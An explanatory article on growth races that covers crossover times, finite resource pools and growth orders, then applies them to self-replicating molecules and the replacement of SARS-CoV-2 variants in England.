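# Exponential growth races: when the faster grower wins and when a head start lasts

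## The arithmetic of growth rates and head starts

A growth race is a competition between two growing quantities, where one started earlier or larger and the other grows faster. Examples include bacteria in a flask, virus strains, investment funds, national economies and, in theory, civilizations spreading between the stars. In all these cases, the same short calculation determines whether the faster grower overtakes, how long that takes, and whether anything is left to compete for by then.

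The *growth rate* of a quantity is its proportional increase per unit of time. An economy of 100 that adds 2 in a year grows at 2% a year, and so does an economy of 5,000 that adds 100. Growth is *exponential* when this rate stays the same at every size. A quantity that starts at A0 and grows at the constant rate a is A0·e^(at) after t years, where e is about 2.718. The rate compounds continuously, so 10% comes to about 10.5% over a full year, a difference small enough to ignore. The natural logarithm, ln(x), is the exponent to which e must be raised to give x, so ln 2 is about 0.69, ln 10 about 2.3 and ln 1,000 about 6.9.

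The *doubling time* is ln 2 divided by the growth rate. At 2% a year, a quantity doubles in 35 years, and at 10% it doubles in 7.

A head start has two measures. The *size ratio* is the leader's size divided by the follower's at the same moment. The *time lead* is how long the follower will need to reach the size the leader has now. If the leader stands at 1,000 and the follower at 1, growing at 10% a year, the size ratio is 1,000 and the time lead is 69 years (ln 1,000 divided by 0.10). One measure can stay fixed while the other grows without limit, so the two are not interchangeable.

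### Catching up

Take a leader A that starts at size A0 and grows at rate a, and a follower B that starts at the smaller size B0 and grows at the higher rate b. The *crossover time* t* is the moment at which the two are equal. Its derivation needs only the exponential formula:

A0·e^(at) = B0·e^(bt)

A0/B0 = e^((b−a)t)

t* = ln(A0/B0) / (b−a)

The faster grower always catches up, provided both rates hold for long enough. Suppose the leader is 1,000 times larger and grows at 2% while the follower grows at 10%. Then t* is 6.9/0.08, or 86 years. Making the leader another ten times larger adds only 2.3/0.08, or 29 years. Because t* depends on the logarithm of the lead, even enormous leads add modest amounts of time. The gap between the rates has a much stronger effect. If the follower grows at 4% instead of 10%, the original 1,000-fold lead lasts 345 years.

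The 86 years also follow from the time lead, which starts at 69 years. The leader keeps growing, but the follower grows at five times the rate, so it covers a year of the leader's growth in a fifth of a year. The time lead therefore shrinks by 0.8 years per year and reaches zero after 69 / 0.8 = 86 years.

An earlier start has the same effect as a larger starting size. If both begin at the same size but the leader begins h years sooner, the leader has grown by a factor of e^(ah) when the follower starts. The formula (again by derivation) becomes t* = ah/(b−a), counted from the follower's start. If the leader has a 100-year head start and grows at 2%, a rival growing at 10% catches up in 25 years. If the leader grows at 10% and the rival at 12%, catching up takes 500 years.

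In demography, a crossover can occur when a small group has more children than its neighbours. Mullan and Haqq-Misra (2018), in *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, warn that "renegade" subpopulations with even slightly higher growth rates can overwhelm the total within a few generations and so upset any forecast built on one average rate. They are right about the direction but seem to overstate the speed. By the crossover formula, a group that makes up 1% of a population and grows one percentage point a year faster than the rest needs about 460 years to become half of it. *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics* (2026) contains the result that, when the total cannot grow at all, only the type with the largest growth coefficient survives.

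The weak point of these calculations is that they assume constant growth rates. In 1975 the astrophysicist Sebastian von Hoerner projected world energy use forward at 7% a year, the pace of Western economies at the time. Mullan and Haqq-Misra found that the rate for 1975–2015 was about 2% a year, which delayed many of von Hoerner's projected dates by centuries. Crossover times are especially sensitive to small changes in growth when the two rates are close. If a follower's growth slips from 12% to 11% while the leader grows at 10%, the crossover time doubles.

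### A pool that runs out

A crossover 345 years away is of little use to the faster grower if the resources run out after 69. Let K be the *resource pool*, the finite stock that the competitors can take before growth must stop or change form. Suppose that every unit taken is an *exclusive claim*, meaning that its holder keeps it and later arrivals cannot use it.

The condition for the leader to win is again a derivation. Putting t* into the leader's growth formula gives the size that each competitor has at the crossover:

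X = A0·(A0/B0)^(a/(b−a))

Together they then hold 2X. If 2X is larger than K, the pool runs out before the crossover, while the leader is still ahead. If 2X is smaller than K, the follower has passed the leader with some of the pool still unclaimed, and takes most of the remainder. So the leader keeps the majority exactly when X exceeds K/2. (This treats both sides as growing at full speed until the last unit is gone.)

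Two races show how much the outcome depends on the exponent a/(b−a), the leader's growth rate divided by the gap between the rates. In both, the leader starts at 1,000, the follower starts at 1, and the pool is 1,000,000.

If the leader grows at 2% a year and the follower at 10%, the exponent is 0.25 and the crossover size is about 5,600, far below half a million. The follower catches up in year 86, when almost 99% of the pool is still free. When the pool runs out in year 138, the leader holds 1.6% of it.

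If the leader grows at 10% and the follower at 12%, the exponent is 5 and the crossover size is 10^18, a trillion times the entire pool. The leader fills the pool in about 69 years, when the follower holds roughly 0.4% of it.

The follower growing at 12% loses, even though the one growing at 10% wins, because its rival also grows fast and uses up the pool before the follower can overtake it. A slow leader can also win, but only if the pool is small. When the leader grows at 2% and the follower at 10%, the leader keeps the majority if the pool is smaller than about 11,000, or eleven times the leader's starting size.

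Microbiologists have a version of this condition for bacteria and yeast. *Tradeoffs between microbial growth phases lead to frequency-dependent and non-transitive selection* (Manhart, Adkar and Shakhnovich, 2016) models two strains that live off one limited nutrient. Each strain waits through a lag phase, then grows exponentially until the food is gone. The experimenter then dilutes the mixture and adds fresh food to begin another round. In this model, selection favours the strain with the shorter lag if the amount of food per starting cell is below a critical value, and the faster grower if it is above that value.

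For two strains that make equally many cells from a unit of food, the formula of Manhart and colleagues is simple enough to check by hand. If one strain starts later than its rival by one of the rival's doubling times but grows 10% faster, it draws level after the rival has doubled eleven times. It therefore gains ground only if there is enough food for the population to grow more than 2^11-fold, or about 2,000-fold. Manhart and colleagues count a strain as winning if its share rises over a round, which matches ending up with the majority only when the strains start out equal. In their model, a strain with a short lag does better if it gets few cells out of each unit of food, because it then uses up the supply before its rival has grown much. This wastefulness can let a slower-growing early starter win at some starting shares, but not at all of them.

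Even a vast pool may not keep a follower safe. In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) calculated when steadily growing energy demand would reach a series of physical ceilings. Each answer has the form k/r, where r is the growth rate and k is a logarithm that depends on the size of the resource. The Sun puts out about two billion times as much power as reaches the Earth. At 15% growth a year, which they give as the recent pace of AI's electricity demand, it would take 143 years to go from using all the sunlight that reaches Earth to using the Sun's entire output.

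The leader still wins the 10%-against-12% race if the pool is enlarged by the same factor of two billion. The pool fills in year 282, some sixty years before the crossover, and the follower ends with a little over a fifth of it, up from 0.4% in the original pool.

### Two competitors on the same curve

In many races, the follower has the same technology or biology as the leader, and so the same growth law, but began h years later. If both sides grow according to dx/dt = f(x), where dx/dt is the amount that a quantity x adds per unit of time, then growth depends only on present size, not on the date or the rival. The follower therefore passes through the same sizes at the same pace, h years after the leader, and the time lead stays at h for as long as the law holds.

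The size ratio depends on the curve. Under exponential growth it stays constant at e^(rh), where r is the shared growth rate and h is the length of the head start. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives the example that if the American economy is eight times the size of the British one and both grow at the same exponential rate, it will still be eight times the size in a century. The ratio is larger when more doublings fit into the lead. A one-year lead gives a ratio of 2:1 if size doubles every year, but 4,096:1 if it doubles every month, because the year then contains twelve doublings.

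A time lead of fixed length is therefore a larger advantage in a faster race. An essay about AI development, *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, conjectures that when technological progress speeds up, the time lead needed for a decisive strategic advantage (Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination) shrinks in proportion. This is exactly true if growth is exponential and domination requires a fixed size ratio. If a ratio of 4,096:1 is enough, the leader must be twelve doublings ahead, which is a lead of twelve years when doubling takes a year and twelve months when it takes a month.

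To match the leader on entry, a late follower must start larger than the leader did, by the factor the leader has grown in the meantime. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an essay on the race to collect solar power in space, estimates this factor at about 80 after four years of self-reinforcing construction, so a follower would need $40 billion to match an original outlay of $500 million.

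Exponential growth is the p = 1 case of the law dx/dt = k·x^p, where the power p is called the *growth order*. Dividing both sides by x gives the growth rate, k·x^(p−1), which is constant when p = 1, falls as x gets larger when p is below 1, and rises when p is above 1. *The monetary growth order* (von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry, 2012) applies this law, previously used in the chemistry of self-copying molecules, to money. In its example, any sum grows 148-fold in a century at 5% interest and p = 1. At p = 0.95, one euro grows 87-fold, a thousand euros 26-fold, and a billion euros only 5.5-fold. The billion is still the largest sum after a century, but its lead shrinks in relative terms.

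The law has an explicit solution for every p other than 1, which Karev and Koonin (2013), in *Parabolic replicator dynamics and the principle of minimum Tsallis information gain*, use for competing molecules:

x(t) = [x0^(1−p) + (1−p)·k·t]^(1/(1−p))

For p below 1, growth is *polynomial* and in the long run follows a fixed power of time. A growth order of 2/3, for instance, gives t³. For p = 2, growth is *hyperbolic*, and the formula becomes x0/(1 − k·x0·t), which reaches infinity at the finite date 1/(k·x0). The table gives the size ratio that a one-year time lead produces under each growth law, derived from these formulas. In the cubic case, both sides start from zero.

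| Growth law, the same for both sides | 1 year after the follower's start | 10 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic, size proportional to t³ | 8 | 1.33 | 1.03 |
| Exponential, doubling every year | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Exponential, doubling every month | 4,096 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Hyperbolic, leader's formula infinite in year 101 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 2 |

In the hyperbolic row, the size ratio stays low for a century and then rises steeply, although the time lead is one year throughout. The ratio equals the follower's remaining time to infinity divided by the leader's. It is 2:1 when the leader has a year to go, 11:1 at five weeks, and about 100:1 at four days.

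Hyperbolic growth also weakens the advantage of a higher growth coefficient. Kamimura and Kaneko (2017) point out in *Exponential growth for self-reproduction in a catalytic reaction network* that when two competitors have different values of k, the one with the larger product of k and starting size reaches infinity first. A follower that starts 1,000 times smaller than the leader, with five times the coefficient, eventually overtakes in an exponential race but never does in a hyperbolic one, because its product is 200 times smaller.

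No real quantity becomes infinite, so a hyperbolic law must break down somewhere, and the outcome of the race depends on how far apart the competitors are when it does. World population is the standard cautionary example. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to population figures from antiquity to the mid-twentieth century, and von Hoerner later calculated that the formula reached infinity in 2026. When Mullan and Haqq-Misra checked the forecast, it implied about 25 billion people, but the actual population was 7.5 billion because birth rates had fallen. A curve that fits the past well is therefore weak evidence that the last, explosive stretch will happen, and nearly all of the leader's advantage in a hyperbolic race comes from that stretch.

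### From exponential to polynomial growth

Growth is exponential when every part of a quantity contributes equally to further growth, and stops being exponential when only some parts can. Kamimura and Kaneko showed this in a simulation of two kinds of molecule that help each other replicate on a grid, where each new molecule needs an empty site next to its parents. When replication was slow, the molecules had time to spread out, and their numbers grew hyperbolically until the grid was full. When replication was fast, they formed a single dense cluster, and only molecules at the edge had empty sites beside them and could reproduce. For a cluster of x molecules, the edge is proportional to x^(1/2) in two dimensions and the surface to x^(2/3) in three. Adding molecules in proportion to the edge or surface at each step makes the cluster grow as t² in two dimensions and t³ in three. The replication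 rules were the same in both cases, and crowding alone changed the growth order.

A civilization spreading through space would meet the same limit on a larger scale. If its demand for energy or living space grows at a constant rate r, and stars are spread evenly around it, the volume it occupies must also grow at rate r. Its radius R must then grow at rate r/3, so its outer edge has to move at speed R·r/3, which increases as R grows. The edge reaches the speed of light, c, when R = 3c/r, and after that the growth can no longer be exponential.

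At 1% growth, the limiting radius is 300 light-years. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) describes the engineer Colin McInnes's "light cage", in which an Earth-sized starting sphere would reach that radius after about 8,000 years. At 2% growth, the radius is 150 light-years, and Mullan and Haqq-Misra report that von Hoerner expected expansion to reach it around the year 2500. They add that a lower top speed reduces the radius in proportion. With ships at a tenth of the speed of light, the radius at 2% growth is 15 light-years, and the edge gets there some 345 years sooner. At 15% growth, the radius is 20 light-years even for ships at the speed of light, and by Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, expansion would reach it in less than 240 years. In all these cases, the galaxy, which is roughly 100,000 light-years across, would still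 be almost entirely unsettled when expansion reached the limit.

From then on the volume grows as the cube of time, and its growth rate keeps falling. A sphere expanding at the speed of light grows by 1% a year at a radius of 300 light-years, and by 0.1% a year at 3,000.

The faster grower's higher rate b therefore helps only until it, too, reaches top speed. If it has not overtaken by then, it has to rely on faster ships. Faster ships also give only a limited advantage if each side has its own space to expand into. Under Karev and Koonin's formula, the relative sizes of freely growing competitors with p below 1 settle at values that depend only on their growth coefficients, not on their starting sizes. For expanding spheres, the long-run ratio of volumes is the cube of the ratio of speeds, so a side with ships that are 10% faster ends up with 1.33 times the volume.

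In this phase, the effect of a pure head start depends on whether the competitors can reach the same resources. Suppose first that two competitors expand at the same speed into separate regions, each with resources that the other cannot reach. If the follower has been expanding for t years and the leader for t + h, the leader is ((t+h)/t)³ times as large as the follower. With a one-year lead, this ratio is 1.33 after ten years and 1.03 after a hundred. The same lead that made one competitor 4,096 times larger while both were doubling every month makes it only 3% larger after a century of expansion, even though the follower is still exactly a year behind.

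Now suppose the same two competitors, again one year apart and equally fast, expand from the same place into the same region, where whoever arrives first has an exclusive claim. The follower reaches every star a year after the leader, so the leader can hold everything and the follower nothing, for as long as the leader spreads in all directions and its claims last. A follower with faster ships could still get past the leader and claim what lies beyond. If better ships become available to both sides, however, the latecomer may not benefit. Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, found that for a civilization that sets out when a rival's domain is already visible, a higher speed limit helps only up to a point, beyond which the rival's first-mover advantage more than cancels the gain.

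Exclusive claims can thus preserve a lead that growth alone would erode. Forethought argues that a country producing 90% of world output thanks to better technology would lose that position as others caught up, unless it had meanwhile taken possession of the solar system's resources. Growth rates and head starts alone don't determine whether such claims would hold, or whether competitors draw on one pool of resources or several, which depends on the particular race. The question in each case, from replicating molecules to interstellar settlement, is whether each competitor has its own room to grow, so that an early lead fades, or whether they share a frontier where the first to arrive keeps what it takes.

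## Replicating molecules under three growth laws

Some molecules can copy themselves, and when several kinds do so in one vessel, they compete for the same building blocks. The outcome matters for research on the origin of life. The first strands of genetic material probably multiplied without enzymes, the catalysts that speed up copying in living cells, and it is not obvious that the best copier would have displaced the rest.

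The biologists Eörs Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith proposed a model in which survival depends on the growth order p. All types survive if p is below 1, only the fittest type survives if p equals 1, and only the type that is already common survives if p is above 1.

### Selection under a fixed total

In the model, each type of molecule multiplies according to dx/dt = k·x^p, with its own coefficient k. An outflow keeps the total constant by removing molecules of every type in proportion to their numbers, as an overflow pipe does in a well-stirred tank. If the total is set to 1, x is a type's share of the tank, and

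dx/dt = k·x^p − φ·x

where φ is the amount that all types together add per unit of time. Dividing by x gives the growth rate of the type's share:

k·x^(p−1) − φ

φ is the same for every type, so types differ only in the first term, the growth per molecule. A type gains share when its growth per molecule is above φ and loses share when it is below.

Suppose an established type has k = 1 and a newcomer has k = 2. The table shows the growth per molecule when the newcomer makes up 1% of the tank, and the newcomer's final share from two different starts.

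| Growth order | Established type's growth per molecule | Newcomer's growth per molecule | Newcomer's final share, starting at 1% | Newcomer's final share, starting at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1/2 | 1.005 | 20 | 80% | 80% |
| p = 1 | 1 | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| p = 2 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0% | 100% |

At p = 1/2, growth per molecule is k/√x, which rises without limit as a type gets rarer. The newcomer therefore grows quickly at first, then slows as it becomes common. The shares stop changing when both types have the same growth per molecule. At that point, the ratio of their shares is the square of the ratio of their coefficients, which makes the shares 4:1 here. The slower type reaches 20% even if it starts with almost nothing.

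At p = 1, growth per molecule is just k, whatever the shares. The newcomer draws level after ln 99/(2 − 1) = 4.6 units of time and goes on to take everything. A larger head start would only have delayed this. (At p = 1/2 the newcomer draws level sooner, after about 1.1 units.)

At p = 2, growth per molecule is k·x, so being common is an advantage. The newcomer's coefficient is twice its rival's, but it starts out so rare that its growth per molecule is only a fiftieth of the rival's, and it dies out. To win, it would have to start with more than a third of the molecules in the tank. If it started as one molecule in a million, it would need a coefficient about a million times its rival's.

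Holding the total constant affects the pace of the race more than its result. For p below 1, Karev and Koonin proved that the shares pass through the same values as in unlimited growth, but at different times.

For any p below 1, the slower type survives, but its share can be tiny. The final ratio of the shares is the ratio of the coefficients k raised to the power 1/(1−p). If one type's k is twice the other's, the final ratio is 4:1 at p = 1/2 but 1,024:1 at p = 0.9. At the second ratio, a tank of 1,000 molecules would have an expected number of less than one molecule of the slower type.

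### Copies that stick to their templates

Most self-copying molecules that chemists have built follow p = 1/2, or close to it, because a finished copy sticks to the strand it was made on. A free strand, the template, picks up two shorter pieces and holds them side by side until they join into a new strand. The new strand stays bound to the template, and neither can serve as a template until they separate.

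The square root arises because strands pair up. Two free strands have to meet to form a pair, so pairs form at a rate proportional to the square of the concentration of free strands, s. They break up at a rate proportional to the concentration of pairs, d. When the two processes balance, s is proportional to √d. If nearly all strands are in pairs, d is about half the total x, so s is also proportional to √x, and a hundredfold increase in x raises s only tenfold. Only free strands produce copies, so dx/dt = k·√x.

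The chemist Günter von Kiedrowski found this law experimentally in 1986. He mixed two three-letter pieces of DNA, CCG and CGG, with a compound that joins them into the six-letter strand CCGCGG. This strand pairs with copies of itself, so it can act as a template for its own production. Bag and von Kiedrowski (1996), in *Templates, autocatalysis and molecular replication*, report that finished strands present at the start sped up the self-copying in proportion to the square root of their concentration.

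The evidence was indirect at first, because most of the pieces joined without any template. According to Patzke and von Kiedrowski (2007), in *Self replicating systems*, changing one chemical group at the joint later made copying almost 10,000 times faster and strengthened it relative to the untemplated reaction. The concentration then visibly followed a parabola early in the experiment. The law also seems to hold beyond DNA. Strazewski (2019), in *The Beginning of Systems Chemistry*, describes a self-copying peptide that follows it, and Plöger and von Kiedrowski (2011), in *A Self-Replicating Peptide Nucleic Acid*, found it in a synthetic relative of DNA.

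Experiments on competition are less conclusive. In one, von Kiedrowski's group let three fragments combine into several products, including the six-letter strand and a four-letter strand that normally dominated. When they added some of the six-letter strand at the start, more of it formed and less of the four-letter strand did. Patzke and von Kiedrowski conclude that a less efficient type may win if it starts at a higher level, which looks like the opposite of survival of everybody.

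The model describes where the shares settle if copying and removal go on indefinitely. But *Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems* points out that most experiments with self-copying molecules include no destruction. The fragments get used up, and the molecules that take them up first keep them. In such a batch, a head start can decide the result even at p = 1/2, because the fragments run out before the shares have settled.

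The growth order also depends on how the molecules are copied. In 1998 von Kiedrowski's group attached the templates to a solid surface. After each round of copying, they released the new strands and attached them elsewhere on the surface, where they could not pair with their templates again. Strazewski reports that growth became exponential. In the model, this change would replace survival of everybody with survival of the fittest.

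### How many types survive

Szathmáry and Gladkih first derived the coexistence of such molecules in 1989. Varga and Szathmáry (1997) gave a general proof in *An extremum principle for parabolic competition*. They showed that when the total is fixed, exactly one equilibrium contains every type, and every mixture that contains some of each type moves towards it. Their proof uses the combined production of all types (φ in the equation above), which reaches its maximum at that equilibrium. They concluded that parabolic growth, the p = 1/2 case, "invariably results in the survival of all competing types".

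Davis, in *Darwinian Aspects of Molecular Evolution at Sublinear Propagation Rates*, disputes the word "invariably". The theorem treats shares as continuous quantities, which can be as small as one likes, but there is no such thing as a third of a molecule. If a tank holds n molecules, a type whose predicted share is below 1/n should disappear. At p = 1/2 a type's predicted share is k² divided by the sum of the squares for all types, so it survives only if

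k > √(sum of all k² / n)

Davis illustrates this with 100 molecules of four types, whose coefficients are 0.06, 0.1, 0.36 and 0.4. The threshold is 0.055, and the types settle at 1, 3, 43 and 53 molecules. Adding a fifth type with a coefficient of 0.41 raises the threshold to almost 0.07, and the weakest type dies out because its coefficient is now below the threshold. Any new type above the threshold raises it further, so if copying errors keep producing such types, the weakest keep disappearing. Davis considers this a form of survival of the fittest, although several types survive rather than one.

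The objection is correct, but how much it matters depends on n. Davis applied the formula to one of von Kiedrowski's experiments, in which a droplet of a millionth of a litre held about 10^14 strands. One kind of strand copied itself almost four times as fast as the other. Pushing the slower kind below the threshold would have taken nearly 7 trillion types as fast as the faster one, and only 4,096 different six-letter strands exist. In a system of 100 molecules, seven or eight such types would be enough. The theorem is therefore a very good approximation for this threshold in anything the size of a test tube.

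Small numbers also undermine the theorem in two ways that the threshold does not account for. First, a type with an expected five molecules can easily lose all of them by chance, and once gone it cannot regrow. Second, the rare type's advantage has a ceiling. The formula k/√x goes to infinity as x approaches zero, but rarity helps only because fewer strands are stuck in pairs. Once nearly all of a type's strands are free, becoming rarer brings no further gain. Meszéna and Szathmáry (2001), in *Adaptive Dynamics of Parabolic Replicators*, note that single strands rarely find each other at low concentrations, so growth stops being parabolic.

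Paczkó, Szathmáry and Szilágyi (2024), in *Stochastic parabolic growth promotes coexistence and a relaxed error threshold*, measured the combined effect in computer simulations. Each run started with equal numbers of ten types of RNA-like strand, each ten letters long. The program tracked every molecule as it was copied (with occasional errors), paired up and separated at random. Each new strand replaced a randomly chosen one, which kept the total fixed. After 10 million copying events, a type counted as a survivor if it still made up at least 0.1% of the population. The table gives the average number of survivors over 50 runs, for three population sizes and three ratios between the copying rates of the fastest and slowest types.

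| Molecules in the tank | Fastest type 2.8 times the slowest | 10 times | 19 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.4 of 10 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| 10,000 | 7.8 | 5.6 | 4.8 |
| 100,000 | 8.7 | 6.2 | 6.0 |

Paczkó and colleagues interpret the losses at small population sizes as support for Davis. The direction of the losses certainly matches Davis's threshold, but they are much heavier than it predicts. With 1,000 molecules and a 19-fold range of copying rates, the expected count under the k² rule is 0.75 molecules for the slowest type and almost seven for the second slowest. Davis's formula predicts that nine types should survive, but on average fewer than three did.

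In the main runs, strands of different types could also pair with each other, and some types had more of the letters G and C, which bind more tightly and so keep strands locked in pairs for longer. In a separate simulation, Paczkó and colleagues gave all types the same proportion of G and C and ruled out mixed pairs. All ten types then survived in a tank of 10,000 molecules with a tenfold range of copying rates, while the main runs with the same population and range kept 5.6. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from mixed pairing and differences in G and C content, and not from small numbers alone.

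Meszéna and Szathmáry had already worked out why mixed pairs matter. If strands pair only with their own type, each type's growth per molecule falls as its own numbers rise, so a type benefits from being rare. If all strands pair with each other equally readily, growth per molecule depends on the total, and is k1/√(x1+x2) for one type and k2/√(x1+x2) for the other. The ratio between these rates is always k1/k2, so rarity brings no benefit and the fitter type takes over, as it does at p = 1. Growth that slows with size therefore protects a weaker competitor only if each competitor is slowed by its own size.

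Coexistence also depends on how molecules disappear. Suppose that single strands decay but pairs do not. A strand of a common type spends much of its life in a pair, but it cannot decay there, so over its lifetime it leaves as many copies as it would if its type were rare, and the fittest type wins. If pairs decay too, time spent in a pair reduces the number of copies a strand leaves. This puts a common type at a disadvantage and allows types to coexist. The outflow in the fixed-total model has the same effect because it removes pairs and single strands alike.

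Paczkó and colleagues also simulated an open tank, with a steady inflow of building blocks and with decay and outflow of strands. Cutting the inflow to a tenth reduced the population roughly tenfold and left fewer types alive. Only one type generally remained at the lowest inflow, when copying rates differed widely and pairs decayed at the fastest rate they tried (still slower than single strands). Scarcity had thinned the population, so a larger fraction of the strands were single. This reduced self-inhibition and moved the competition towards survival of the fittest. Tight binding slows copying but also protects a strand from decay, so the survivor was not necessarily the fastest copier. With plentiful inflow, the tank could hold more types than the four kinds of building block, which would be impossible if growth were simply proportional to numbers and resources.

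### When only the common type survives

Molecules have to help each other multiply for p to be above 1. If copying requires a template to meet a helper of its own kind, the number of meetings rises with the square of the concentration, and p is 2. The best-known design is the *hypercycle*, which Manfred Eigen proposed in 1971 and developed with Peter Schuster. It is a ring of molecule types in which each type helps copy the next, and the last helps copy the first. Once one ring is established, a better ring that starts from a few molecules cannot displace it, because the new ring's molecules rarely meet each other.

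Outside chemistry, Karev and Koonin give world population as an established example of p = 2, and Strazewski adds livestock and crops. These populations did grow at a rising rate for long periods, but that alone does not make them cases of survival of the common, because an incumbent is safe only when its own size speeds up its own growth. Strazewski attributes the acceleration to better food, fertilizer, health and transport. Fertilizer helps a wheat variety whether or not it is already common, and if people everywhere benefit from the same inventions, a small group gains as much as a large one. As with the mixed pairs, when growth depends on the total, the ratio between two competitors' growth rates does not depend on their shares, so the fitter one can still invade.

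Limited resources end the accelerating phase in every case. If building blocks flow into a tank at a constant rate and each new molecule uses up a fixed number of them, the total number of molecules added per unit of time is capped, however many helpers are present. Growth is then linear at best, and it stops when losses match the inflow. The established type still keeps its position, because a shortage of building blocks slows copying by the same factor for every type. A newcomer with k = 2 and 1% of the tank still has a fiftieth of its rival's growth per molecule. To increase its share, it needs a place where it is not rare, such as a separate droplet in which it can multiply before it meets the established type.

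## Virus variants that overtook an established rival

A new virus variant can displace an established one without first building up its numbers somewhere else. Each infected person infects a certain average number of others whether the variant is rare or common, so growth is exponential and a small share is not in itself a handicap. The best-measured example is SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. In England, three successive variants each started from a handful of cases against a rival with thousands of new cases a day, and almost completely replaced it within one to six months.

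### The log-odds line

Epidemiologists measure the race by the new variant's *odds*, which are its new cases divided by the old variant's new cases. Odds of 1 mean that the two are level. If the old variant grows at rate a and the new one at rate b, the odds are one exponential divided by another:

new/old = (starting odds)·e^((b−a)t)

ln(new/old) = ln(starting odds) + (b−a)·t

The logarithm of the odds therefore follows a straight line over time, with a slope equal to the difference between the growth rates. The line reaches zero at the crossover time.

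Suppose a variant makes up 1 in 10,000 cases and its growth rate is 0.1 per day higher than its rival's. Its log odds start at −9.21 and rise by 0.1 a day, so it reaches half of all cases after 92 days. It stays below 1% for the first 46 days, and 46 days after the halfway point it reaches 99%. If it had started ten times rarer, it would have needed only 23 more days to reach half.

The slope stays the same when both growth rates change by the same amount. Vöhringer, Sanderson and colleagues (2021) express this in equations in *Genomic reconstruction of the SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in England*. A lockdown or a change in people's behaviour multiplies the numbers of every variant by the same factor, and the factor cancels when one variant's numbers are divided by the total. This assumes that all the variants take equally long to pass from one person to the next.

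A takeover can therefore be visible in the odds even when it isn't visible in the case counts. Total cases fell during England's second national lockdown in November 2020, but in 246 of 315 local authorities the new Alpha variant was growing while the other variants shrank. The third lockdown, from January 2021, was strict enough to shrink Alpha too, but the takeover continued. By 1 April Alpha had fallen from about 50,000 new cases a day to 2,750, while the previous leader, B.1.177, had fallen to fewer than ten.

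### Alpha, Delta and Omicron in England

Alpha appeared in Kent, in south-east England, in September 2020. In *Estimated transmissibility and impact of SARS-CoV-2 lineage B.1.1.7*, Davies, Abbott and colleagues (2021) used more than 150,000 virus genomes from across the UK to estimate that Alpha's growth rate exceeded B.1.177's by 0.104 per day. They assumed that 5.5 days pass between one infection and the next. Over that time, the advantage compounds to e^(0.104 × 5.5), or 1.77, so an Alpha case would infect 77% more people than a B.1.177 case. By 29 March 2021, Alpha made up roughly 95% of new infections in England.

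Other methods gave different figures. Erik Volz and colleagues estimated that an Alpha case infected 1.5 to 2.0 times as many people as a case of other variants. *Changes in symptomatology, reinfection, and transmissibility associated with the SARS-CoV-2 variant B.1.1.7* gives an estimate of 1.35 times, with a wide margin of error. In the models that Davies and colleagues fitted to British data, Alpha's growth-rate advantage ranges from 0.067 to 0.118 per day. A variant would grow from 1 in 10,000 cases to half of all cases in 137 days at the low end and 78 days at the high end. Alpha overtakes its rivals at either rate, but the difference is large for a health service preparing for a winter wave.

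Delta first appeared in English samples in March 2021, and on 26 June it accounted for 98% of them. Vöhringer and colleagues estimated that it grew 59% more than Alpha every 5.1 days, a growth-rate advantage of about 0.09 per day.

Omicron was much faster. According to *Dynamics of competing SARS-CoV-2 variants during the Omicron epidemic in England*, which uses swabs from a population survey, Delta was still about twelve times as common as Omicron on 7 December 2021. The two were level by 14 December, and Omicron's share had reached 90% by 23 December. By the log-odds formula, Omicron's advantage was 0.36 per day in the first week and 0.24 per day over the next nine days.

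*The Spread of SARS-CoV-2 Variant Omicron* (Grabowski, Kochańczyk and Lipniacki, 2022) compares the three takeovers by a single method, using the four weeks in which each newcomer gained fastest in the UK. The newcomer's odds against its established rival multiplied by 2.7 a week for Alpha, 3.2 for Delta and 8.1 for Omicron. Converted to daily rates in the table, the figures for Alpha and Delta are well above the other estimates because they cover only the fastest weeks. The duration of Alpha's takeover comes from *Selection for infectivity profiles in slow and fast epidemics*.

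| Newcomer and rival | Advantage per day | Advantage per day in the fastest four weeks | Takeover in England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha over B.1.177 (in the third column, over all earlier strains) | 0.10 | 0.14 | From about 0% to almost 100% in 25 weeks |
| Delta over Alpha | 0.09 | 0.17 | From first samples in March 2021 to 98% on 26 June |
| Omicron over Delta | 0.36, then 0.24 | 0.30 | From 8% to 90% in 16 days |

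Paton, Overton and Ward (2022), in *The rapid replacement of the Delta variant by Omicron*, could not fit Omicron's line with one slope. Their best model has a sudden break between 14 and 15 December, when the slope fell by about 54%. The break came at the same time in every region, although Omicron already had 78% of cases in London and only 23% in the North East. If competition between the variants had caused the slowdown, it should have come at the same stage of the takeover in each region, and therefore on different dates. Paton and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people changed their behaviour, perhaps in response to public health messages, in a way that affected Omicron more than Delta.

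### What the advantage consists of

The *reproduction number*, R, is the average number of people each infected person infects. The *generation time*, T, is the time between catching the virus and passing it on. If T is the same for everyone, cases multiply by R every T days, so the growth rate is ln(R)/T. A variant can therefore gain an advantage from a higher R or a different T. Its R can be higher because it spreads more easily or because more people are susceptible to it.

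A shorter generation time helps a variant only while the epidemic is growing. Suppose two variants both have an R of 1.5, but one takes 4 days per generation and the other 5.5. The first grows at 0.101 per day and the second at 0.074. If a lockdown lowers both to an R of 0.8, the first shrinks at 0.056 per day and the second at 0.041, so the first variant's share of cases falls.

Davies and colleagues used this difference to test five explanations for Alpha's success. If Alpha's only advantage had been a shorter generation time, its share should have dropped under the strict rules of late December 2020, but it did not. Escape from existing immunity also fitted the data poorly. A higher chance of infection per contact fitted best, but a longer infectious period also fitted well, and combining all five mechanisms in one model did not show which was responsible.

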